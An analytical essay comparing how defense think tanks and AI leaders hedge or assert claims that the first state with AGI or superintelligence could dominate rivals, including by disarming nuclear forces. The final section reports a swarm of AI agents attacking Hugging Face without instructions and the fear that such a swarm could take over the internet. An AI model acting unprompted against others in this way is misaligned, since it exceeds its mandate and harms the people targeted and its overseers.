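# Think-Tank Caution and AI-Community Confidence About Military Dominance Through AGI

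## The claim in dispute and the words used to state it

Writers on artificial intelligence and national security disagree about what the first country to build very advanced AI would gain. Some leaders of AI companies, and forecasters who work close to them, expect that country to dominate its rivals, perhaps even disarm their nuclear forces. Analysts at defense research organizations (think tanks and military research bodies that study security policy, often for government clients) mostly treat such dominance as a possibility worth planning for, and some doubt it.

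Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the confident view in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Nine months later, Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organization RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that artificial general intelligence "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through a "decisive wonder weapon".

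Aschenbrenner said "will" and Mitre said "might," but they were also talking about different things. Aschenbrenner meant superintelligence, and dominance that extends to a rival's nuclear arsenal. Mitre meant AGI, which is a lower bar, and said nothing about disarming a nuclear power. His example of a wonder weapon was a cyber capability that finds holes in enemy defenses so well that the enemy cannot strike back in cyberspace.

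### The basic terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Mitre's definition covers both human-level and superhuman systems. The political scientist James Fearon applies the term more broadly, to everything from current language models to hypothetical machines far beyond human analysis, because he wants his argument to hold for all of them. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a volume that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

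Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it similarly. Fearon is unhappy with any such definition because he thinks nobody can yet conceive of what it describes. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. Much of the disagreement depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI would go from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability.

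The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a 2017 critique of the book). Bostrom's holder could be a machine or a government, but in arguments about military competition it is usually a state, and the phrase means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the notion is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which the holder needs an effective answer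 to every possible move by its opponents. Mitre's "first-mover advantage" is a far weaker idea. It is whatever a state gains by reaching a technology before its rivals, and it may last a few months.

Two more terms come from nuclear strategy. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing an attack. A splendid first strike destroys or disables all of an enemy's means of retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, speaking on the podcast 80,000 Hours with the former White House official Nikita Lalwani, noted that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine probably can't win in any meaningful sense.

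### Who argues what

The AI side includes Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority", a line that *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites as a motive for racing. The same side includes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors Eric Schmidt, who has run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who has run the data company Scale AI. Pimpale joined more recently with *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). RAND is the central institution on the other side, with Mitre, his co-author Joel Predd and the deterrence specialist Edward Geist. Fearon, an academic, published his doubts through RAND, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy have made a similar case from outside defense research.

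The groups are not sharply divided. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that AI's integration into military operations "promises to revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons". Fearon cited that sentence as typical of the view he was arguing against. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly qualify their claims with "may", "might" and "could". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) draws on both the RAND paper behind Mitre's testimony and Aschenbrenner's essay as sources for a single doctrine, that powerful AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage.

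### Four steps inside one claim

"The first state with superintelligence will dominate its rivals" sounds like one prediction. For a rival with nuclear weapons it is at least four, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. Arrival: AGI, or something beyond it, exists by a given date.
2. Lead: one state gets far ahead of the others and stays there long enough to use the gap.
3. Disarmament: the lead is enough to defeat rivals' nuclear retaliation.
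4. Use: the leaders of that state trust the capability and act on it.

Disarmament belongs in the chain because a state can have a very large lead and still have very little power to compel others. Fearon notes that North Korea's economy is minuscule beside that of the United States, China or South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's, yet Washington lacks leverage wherever Moscow cares enough to threaten escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance," which lets a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence survives, from a "strategic monopoly," which also upends the nuclear balance. Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour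 ground campaign. Because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the war is evidence for subnuclear dominance at most.

Some apparent disagreements disappear once the steps in the claim are separated. In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on computers, while Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo mutual nuclear vulnerability. They could both be right, because Brundage is forecasting when such AI will arrive and Fearon is questioning whether AGI would let one state disarm another. Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on how soon AGI or superintelligence comes.

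Other authors are concerned with the lead. Mitre reminded the senators that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than reaching the breakthrough first. If AGI follows that pattern, being first may bring rather little advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a technology which spreads gradually, as industrial machinery did, would not necessarily give its leading developer a decisive military advantage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed, however, that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He was commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. Without rapid change, he wrote, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

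Use gets the least attention, at least from the confident side. When Aschenbrenner discusses nuclear deterrents, he lists sensors, tiny drones and missile interceptors, which are all matters of capability. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe someone who told him that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Nobody can rehearse the attack, and an error would mean losing cities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, considers what the rival believes. Even if a disarming strike is technically a fantasy, he argues, a state that fears one is coming may start a war by attacking first.

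Aschenbrenner and Fearon still disagree about disarmament itself, even for the same AI system and the same arsenal. Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence could probably take out an adversary's nuclear forces preemptively. Fearon thinks it could not do so with high confidence if the adversary has deployed those forces to survive an attack.

### Four ways of sounding cautious

Authors can weaken a claim, or seem to, in several ways, and the ways do different work.

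A probability word expresses doubt about whether an event will happen. Aschenbrenner writes "will" about dominance in general but "it seems likely" about nuclear deterrents. Mitre's "might" is weaker and vaguer, because it means only that something is possible, without specifying how likely it is.

When a claim is conditional, the doubt shifts to whether the condition will be met. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research. Lalwani, who is more skeptical, grants that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. These statements are nearly compatible. Aschenbrenner and Lalwani disagree about how likely the condition is, but neither statement gives a probability.

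An author can also say that something is unknown. Aschenbrenner concedes that "we don't know the limits of science", but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. Fearon says he does not know whether an AI could realistically blind an adversary's military networks while protecting its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers who take superintelligence very seriously, lists as open questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like, how intelligent an AI would have to be to provide it, and whether cyberattacks would be sufficient. Such admissions widen the range of outcomes an author should take seriously, but they don't by themselves make dominance less probable.

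The last kind is the institutional disclaimer. The first footnote of Mitre's testimony states that its opinions and conclusions "are the author's alone" and do not represent RAND or its sponsors. The footnote identifies whose opinions they are but gives no information about probability. Mitre could have attached it to a flat prediction of American victory. Counting disclaimers as doubt therefore overstates how doubtful think tanks are.

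Skeptics do not always hedge either. Fearon opens his chapter by calling the end of nuclear vulnerability "not likely" and closes it by writing that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution", but he presents no new evidence in between that would justify the greater certainty.

### The intelligence scale, and what happens when steps multiply

American intelligence agencies have a fixed vocabulary for this problem. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), under a mandate that, according to the National Intelligence University, Congress issued in 2004 after the September 11 attacks and the flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons. Analysts who state a likelihood must choose from one of two parallel sets of terms:

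| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst could have low confidence in a judgment that something is very likely. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence.

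These rules bind intelligence agencies, not RAND or Aschenbrenner, but they are a useful standard for comparison. The scale includes neither "might" nor "may". In a survey in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, the probability analysts most often assigned to "may" was 50 percent. Anyone who read Mitre's "might" that way would think he was giving a wonder weapon a 50 percent chance, but nothing in his testimony supports a number that high, or any number.

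For "likely", and for "seems likely" too, the analysts' most common figure was 70 percent. Suppose, then, that someone judges each of the four steps likely and puts 70 percent on each, given that the earlier ones have happened. Arrival and a lead together come to 49 percent. Adding disarmament brings the total to 34 percent, and adding use brings it to 24:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

On the directive's scale, 24 percent is "unlikely", so someone can consistently think every step likely and the whole claim unlikely. The numbers are illustrative and not taken from any author, but the result does not depend on choosing 70 percent. At 80 percent per step, the top of the "likely" band, the product is 41 percent, which is still "unlikely". A forecaster would need about 86 percent on every step to call the whole claim likely.

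A confident forecaster could fairly reply that the steps are correlated. A takeoff fast enough to give one state a large lead might also make disarmament much easier, and then the probabilities of the later steps, given the earlier ones, should be well above 70 percent. If each of the four steps is 95 percent likely, the product is 81 percent, or "very likely". Disagreement about a single step can also change the total substantially. With the other three at 70 percent, lowering disarmament from 95 percent to 10 reduces the total from 33 percent to 3.

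The chain also covers only one route to dominance. A rival might give in to a threat alone, in which case the leading state's trust in its weapon matters less than the rival's fear of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of winning through persuasion and propaganda, or through an economic lead that a state later converts into stable control. Any chance of success by these other routes would add to the 24 percent.

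## How defense research organizations word their assessments

RAND's writers on AGI seldom offer numbers for such a chain. They usually argue that an event is plausible and would matter a great deal, so governments should prepare for it. Much of this advice comes from RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which began in December 2023. Mitre and Predd describe the initiative in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* as "fueled by debate and disagreement".

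### Fifteen documents and no probability of dominance

This comparison covers fifteen documents on advanced AI and national security. Eleven are from RAND, and the dated ones run from February 2025 to July 2026. The other four come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, the Federation of American Scientists and the US Marine Corps's university press. The documents are not a random sample of defense research, and none come from the Carnegie Endowment, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the International Institute for Strategic Studies or the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so the pattern mainly reflects RAND's wording.

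None of the fifteen pieces gives a numerical probability that AGI would make a single state dominant, either in the main text of the longer ones, such as Mitre's testimony, or in the abstracts and summaries of others. A headline estimate would normally appear in an abstract or summary, but a full paper could still contain a number that its abstract omits.

Mitre and Predd's February 2025 paper came first, and Mitre's Senate testimony a month later drew on it. In July 2025 RAND published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a set of scenarios for the world after AGI (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025). In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) asked European governments for a preparedness plan.

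RAND's 2026 papers focus more on getting through the transition without a war. They include *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an undated essay by the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, has the same aim. The most recent of the fifteen is *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, July 2026).

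| Document | Key wording | Number or date | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre, March 2025 | AGI "might enable" a decisive wonder weapon | "in the next few years", inside a hypothetical question | Take AGI seriously and plan for it |
| Pavel and colleagues, July 2025 | Whoever controls such systems "could fundamentally reshape the global order" | 50% by 2047 for machines automating all human tasks, taken from a survey | Start preparing now, and keep the American lead |
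| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | "AGI may be near" | Six months, for the plan and not for AGI | Put a preparedness report before the European Council |
| Mazarr, undated | Danger of disarming superweapons is "not so great" | First AI-enabled threats "possibly within the next several months" | Mutual restraint and resilience |
| Predd and colleagues, March 2026 | Two "prerequisites" for benefiting from AI | None in the abstract | Build a security architecture that keeps competitors stable |
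| Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026 | "Expectations" of an overwhelming advantage drive the race | None in the abstract | Avoid disaster on any path and keep options open |
| Jackson, July 2026 | Resilience "could be" a source of advantage | None in the abstract | Compete over the long run, on net benefits |

### "Plausible, so plan for it"

Mitre hedges his claims about what will happen but rarely his claims about how much it would matter. He calls the emergence of AGI plausible and its pace uncertain. Four of his five national security problems are things AGI "might" do, and the fifth is something the pursuit of it "could" do. But when he imagines a lab that can supply the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button, he writes that the implications "are profound". (In the video that RAND posted with the testimony, they are "substantial".) His only date is in that scenario,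 where he asks what the government would do if a lab announced this in the next few years. Because he poses it as a question, it can't later be scored as a forecast.

In the video, Mitre also says that officials should understand the current state of the technology, which private companies, not the government, are building. They should plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. They should also look for military applications, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", by giving operators enough computing power and suitable networks to experiment with. Mitre's wording is cautious ("might"), but he wants the military to find out whether the weapon is possible.

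Mitre and Predd recommend planning for AGI without saying how probable it is. They accept AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities as a "technically credible possibility", because the opposite assumption would leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives", and they add "if it arrives". They argue that preparing for AGI that never arrives would waste some effort, while failing to prepare for AGI that does arrive would leave a government without ideas when it needs them. The podcast The Trajectory similarly reports Predd's view that AGI is credible but deeply uncertain, and that leaders should assume it will be transformational if it arrives.

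The reasoning can be written as a rule. Suppose an outcome has probability *p*, preparing for it costs *C*, and preparation would avert losses of *L* if the outcome occurred. On a simple comparison of expected costs, preparing is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a set of contingency plans costs $10 million and would avert $100 billion in losses, the threshold is 0.01 percent. Anyone who finds AGI "plausible" will put the probability above that, and a more exact number wouldn't change the decision. But if the preparation costs $50 billion and averts the same losses, the threshold is 50 percent, and "plausible" is too vague to decide whether to spend the money. These figures are invented, but they show why advice of this kind works for studies, plans and monitoring but not for a crash program to reach AGI first, and still less for a preventive attack on a rival's data centers.

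Several of the documents keep to inexpensive measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports on a meeting where two members of Congress and experts from RAND, Carnegie and elsewhere discussed "no-regrets" actions, steps worth taking however the technology develops. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian center, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of developments, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Negele and colleagues want their European preparedness report delivered in about six months because AGI "may be near". That is a tight deadline to base on the word "may", but it is defensible because a report is inexpensive.

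Leaving out a probability still makes these assessments less useful to readers. Mitre's "might" is consistent with a wonder weapon appearing next year and with none appearing by 2035, so neither outcome would show much about whether he was right. The word also doesn't help a general decide how much of a budget to move toward AGI. Readers can't tell whether RAND's researchers disagree with one another. Mitre thinks a decisive weapon might emerge and Mazarr thinks the danger is not so great, but both could have a probability of 5 percent in mind. Nor can readers tell whether RAND's estimate of the likelihood of dominance has fallen since Mitre testified, or whether its researchers have become interested in other questions.

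An assessment is easier to check if it states what would have to be true for a lead to last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) tries this for economic power. It describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early advantage wears away, and another in which AGI differs enough from past technologies for a leader to entrench its position permanently. The report offers a framework for telling the two cases apart and says that the debate has often rested on competing intuitions, but it does not estimate how likely either case is. Still, later data can show whether a rival is catching up, while a judgment that dominance is "plausible" is harder to check. Economic dominance would not by itself remove a rival's nuclear weapons, though.

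### Scenarios that are "perhaps unlikely"

Pavel and colleagues come closest to describing dominance in detail, but they say plainly that they are not predicting it. Their eight scenarios vary by whether one actor or several develop AGI, and by whether the result favors the United States, its adversaries, neither side, or no one because development stops. They focus on the largest potential impacts of AGI, which they call "perhaps unlikely but significant", and say elsewhere that they chose the most consequential futures, including low-probability "tail risks", over the most probable ones.

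"Perhaps unlikely" and "tail risk" imply different probabilities. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent, while a tail risk is usually much rarer. The wording also applies to the extreme outcomes as a group, so it doesn't indicate whether American dominance is more or less likely than, say, a takeover by AGI systems. The only percentage in the main text that bears on the future of AGI comes from a survey of AI researchers, and it concerns when machines might automate all human tasks, not who would gain.

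The vagueness follows from assumption-based planning, a technique RAND has long used, in which analysts identify what a plan takes for granted and then look for signs that those assumptions are failing. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, then ask what else each future would require, so their study can't be used to estimate how likely transformation is. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the newsletter item that announced the report, is more tentative and opens its question with "If AGI emerges". Pavel and colleagues also conducted 26 interviews, mostly with AI specialists, and warn that the scenarios may reflect those specialists' technical focus.

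The scenario nearest to Aschenbrenner's forecast is "The New '90s", in which American companies reach AGI in close partnership with the government, and foreign competitors trail by more than a year in creating it and by years in using it. For this to happen, the United States has to build AGI largely without help from other countries, keep it away from hostile ones, and align it with human intentions. AGI must also favor offense over defense, which leads Washington to take direct control, and it must not undermine the government's legitimacy. The paper describes the historical analogies for this scenario, which include the American position after the Cold War and Britain's early lead in industry, as weaker than those for other scenarios.

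In this scenario, the United States gains economic growth, military strength and the power to decide who may use the technology, but no country's nuclear arsenal is disarmed. The United States is dominant but still has nuclear-armed rivals. In a milder scenario in the same report, where several democracies lead together, Pavel and colleagues say it is not clear that technical leadership in AI brings even a geopolitical advantage, because a country that follows quickly might do well enough. The people they interviewed disliked the idea that the United States would simply "win" or "lose".

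The report still takes dominance seriously, and its other scenarios show why. In one, AGI suits authoritarian government and China pulls ahead. In another, China believes it is about to fall permanently behind and considers force, perhaps against Taiwan. The report compares this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, but notes that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might restrain it.

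The report firmly urges policymakers to begin preparing, saying it "cannot overstate how imperative it is" to do so, and quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. It says it offers no specific policy recommendations based on the scenarios' assumptions. Yet its conclusion calls investment in American AI leadership "a foundational strategy" across several favorable scenarios, which most people would consider a recommendation. A reader could reasonably conclude from a report about "perhaps unlikely" outcomes that the United States must stay ahead.

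### Declining to bet on dominance

RAND researchers also will not rule out military dominance through AGI, but several of them advise the United States not to build its strategy around achieving it.

The clearest case is Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond, and they draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry. They describe an all-out race to AGI, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, as a serious danger to the United States, but they don't say in their abstract that this belief is false.

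Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they change. The second proposal would make little sense if they thought such capabilities posed no danger, so the strategy prepares for a rival's breakthrough without relying on an American one. They add that Rideout is meant to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It therefore does not need a forecast of which course is likely.

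Mazarr is more willing to forecast. He is answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who argue that states will sabotage any rival that reaches for sole control of superintelligence, a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". He thinks they are describing a sudden leap in a world that is "not likely to exist". In his view, superintelligence "will emerge from a thousand incremental steps", and no single moment will allow a state to impose absolute hegemony. His "will" is as firm as anything in Aschenbrenner, though he predicts the opposite. He does allow that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his whole assessment.

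Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programs. It adds better intelligence about those programs, continued investment in AI, and protection for society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. The investment is meant to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, which Mazarr considers highly unlikely, in case the transition is less gradual than he expects. He also wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate, so that neither could expect to get away with an attack aided by superintelligence.

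Predd and colleagues start from human control instead of military balance. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that building the conditions for that requires enough stability among competing powers. Introducing a Chinese translation of their paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, for Fudan University, Yuan (2026) highlights its claim that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". They share that interest only while neither government is sure of winning, because a state that fully expected to dominate would have little reason to fear losing its self-determination, except perhaps to the AI.

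Other papers focus less on a single decisive moment. Jackson compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In his view, a country that reaches the most advanced systems first could still lose if it handles the accidents badly. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. Mitre had listed most of these in his testimony as balances that widespread AGI could upset.

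Burdette and his co-authors call their work a preliminary assessment and say the US military "might need to change" how it operates, but their advice is concrete. They recommend using AI to support large numbers of forces, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which subordinate commanders decide how to carry out their orders. None of these measures depends on one country getting a wonder weapon, and a force that is good at deception would be harder for anyone's AI to find.

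Outside RAND, the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig made the point more bluntly in a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. Its outline describes relying on a future "messianic" AGI as a strategic error when uneven breakthroughs are already available. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which CNAS carried, mentions the possibility that whoever reaches AGI first "could gain a strategic and permanent advantage". The article presents this as a concern that has set off a race, without endorsing it. It then says that no one knows whether AGI is possible, recommends humility as a starting point, and asks for precautions against the worst outcomes anyway. Apart from the call for humility, its position closely resembles Mitre's.

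### Where the pattern breaks

Work published by military institutions is not always cautious. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) writes that the next decade or less "should see" AI that surpasses human thinking. His abstract predicts that strategy and warfare will face "immediate and total disruption" as a result, and that conventional military frameworks will not be able to contain the technology. Like Mitre's testimony, the article hedges the date more than the consequence, but without Mitre's "might". The abstract does not name a country that would gain dominance.

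The volume that RAND and Perry World House published in September 2025 is a more instructive exception, because its firm claims count against dominance and some passages are firmer than others. Fearon claims that AGI would not let a state carry out a disarming strike with high confidence against a well-prepared adversary. In the introduction, the volume's editors, who include Mitre and Predd, describe his argument more firmly, saying that the complexity of such a strike, the impossibility of testing it and the defender's many countermeasures create "insurmountable obstacles".

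Saying that the obstacles to an attack are insurmountable is a stronger claim than saying that an attacker could not have high confidence of success. An attack could have a 60 percent chance of success and fall far short of high confidence, and a leader facing the loss of several cities would be mad to order it. If the obstacles are insurmountable, the chance is zero. The difference may not matter much to a president deciding whether to strike, since either is reason enough not to. It matters a lot to a country deciding how much to spend on protecting its submarines and missiles, because it could not tolerate a 60 percent risk of losing them but would not need to spend anything if the risk were zero.

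Kreps and colleagues' volume does keep some of Fearon's qualifications on the same page. The introduction says that AGI will not enable a "reliable" first strike against a "well-postured" adversary, and that AGI is "unlikely" to repeal the logic of the nuclear age. It later discusses what follows "even if Fearon is right", which allows that he may be wrong. The one-sentence description in the front summary states without qualification that AGI "will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability". Fearon ends his own chapter with much the same certainty.

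Six months after telling senators that AGI might enable a decisive wonder weapon, Mitre put his name to an introduction that contains the phrase "insurmountable obstacles". The two statements are compatible, because his Senate example was a cyberattack and Fearon was writing about nuclear forces. But Mitre called his example a "splendid first cyber strike", borrowing nuclear strategists' term for the kind of attack that the introduction says AGI will not make reliable.

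## How AI leaders and forecasters word their predictions

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner hedges his claim about nuclear forces once. He gives the passage the unqualified heading "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", then writes "it seems likely" in the next sentence. A paragraph later he drops the hedge, writing that it "would simply be no contest" and that the leading state could obliterate a rival's military power without heavy casualties of its own.

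"Seems likely" and "no contest" imply different probabilities. The CIA's analysts most often read "seems likely" as 70 percent, which would leave a 30 percent chance that even superintelligence can't disarm a nuclear power. "No contest" leaves almost no chance of that. Between the two phrases, Aschenbrenner lists things the leading state could build, but he gives no reason to move from 70 percent to near certainty. Fearon makes the same kind of shift, from "not likely" to "will not", so people who don't work on AI do this too.

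Aschenbrenner is steadier about conventional forces. He writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and he finds it clear that older militaries would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He allows that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow things down, but answers that a billion superintelligent scientists "will be able to do a lot", a claim that is hard to dispute but too vague for military planning.

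### The same factor of ten, with different verbs

Aschenbrenner bases how long a lead must last on how much superintelligence would speed up military research. He expects it to fit a century of progress into less than a decade, a speedup of at least ten times. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991. He doesn't do this calculation himself, but it would explain why he thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" could be enough.

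Aschenbrenner calls it only plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be decisive. A lead that short would require a much larger speedup than a longer one. If progress were ten times faster, three months would be worth two and a half years, which is less time than a major weapon usually takes to get from design to service. For three months to be worth 25 years, progress would have to be 100 times faster. A smaller speedup could be enough if the first superintelligent systems were useful as weapons straight away, for instance by hacking.

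In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use the same factor of ten in a hypothetical scenario but decline to make a forecast. They ask the reader to "consider a world" in which, by 2030, AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. That pace would produce a century's worth of results by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines was first deployed. They write that no military organization has experience that prepares it for "a century of military science occurring every decade". Aschenbrenner predicts much the same compression, writing, "That is the situation we will face".

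Pruet and his co-authors say they avoid predicting timelines or how capable AI will eventually become. In one of their two limiting cases, AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it. In the other, it improves abruptly, and a small lead in reaching some threshold might be decisive. The intermediate case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. They don't say which case is most likely.

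The OpenAI writers explain why they offer no numbers, something RAND's writers seldom explain. NATO's science organization has studied how long advances in various military technologies should take, but the OpenAI writers judge AI's effect on those timescales too uncertain to quantify at present. They also interviewed senior national security officials, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict the future of AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Some of the caution in their paper may therefore come from the defense world, whose work they also cite.

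Still, Pruet and colleagues warn that caution can be risky. Current defense plans assume that science will advance at its historical pace. If AI speeds it up markedly, planners who keep to that "seemingly conservative" assumption will be taking a growing risk. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes "we don't know" to mean "probably not".

### Amodei on the nuclear deterrent

Amodei's wording has varied more than Aschenbrenner's, partly because he has written more. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wanted democracies to have "robust military superiority". This is an aim rather than a prediction, and a coalition could achieve it while its rivals kept all their warheads.

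Amodei took up the nuclear objection directly in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes there about "powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He notes that some people trust nuclear weapons to deter whoever controls such a system, but he is "not totally sure we can be confident" in that. He names a few possible ways for AI to defeat the deterrent, but allows that they may not be feasible and that the deterrent may hold. He concludes that "it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

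Mitre and Predd make the same argument about AGI, and Amodei makes it about a failure of nuclear deterrence. Someone who was 90 percent sure that American submarines would survive could truthfully use Amodei's phrase, "not totally sure". Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, is therefore making a much weaker claim about nuclear deterrence than Aschenbrenner does.

In the same essay, Amodei suggests that a nuclear arsenal could survive intact and still fail to protect its owner. An attacker might send a drone swarm and bet that the victim wouldn't start a nuclear war over it. Or a country might fall to AI-driven surveillance and propaganda so gradually that there was never a clear moment for a nuclear response. Neither scenario requires a disarming strike, so doubts about whether anyone could carry one out don't rule out either. Amodei presents these as possibilities too, and doesn't estimate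 how likely they are.

Amodei is far more confident when he leaves nuclear weapons out. He writes that if one country's military owned the AI geniuses and other countries had nothing equivalent, "it is hard to see how they could defend themselves", and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a country's military and economic strength will likely come mainly from AI if anything close to powerful AI arrives soon. He added that a state three years behind "could be" like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

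The verb in that comparison is cautious, but most people will remember the image, which is not. The swordsmen also have no nuclear missiles, so the comparison has the same gap as Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example. In the June essay, Amodei doesn't discuss nuclear deterrence and mentions nuclear weapons only to say how much AI may change geopolitics.

To show where the advantage would come from, he imagines 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. But he leaves out the factories, minerals, electricity and test sites that a drone program also needs. Ten million brilliant engineers would still have to wait for these, at least at first.

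Amodei's most recent essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is mainly about a different danger. It gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Neither reason concerns a rival's nuclear arsenal. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, a more precise timeframe than he has given for any state's military dominance.

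Amodei also argued in that September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that democracies need enough military and technological strength to defend themselves, but he asks how a marginal lead on a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics are left out of the account. The same questions apply to the June essay. Amodei could reply that a big enough lead in AI would soon produce a lead in factories too, but he would then need to say how big the AI lead must be and how long the effect would take.

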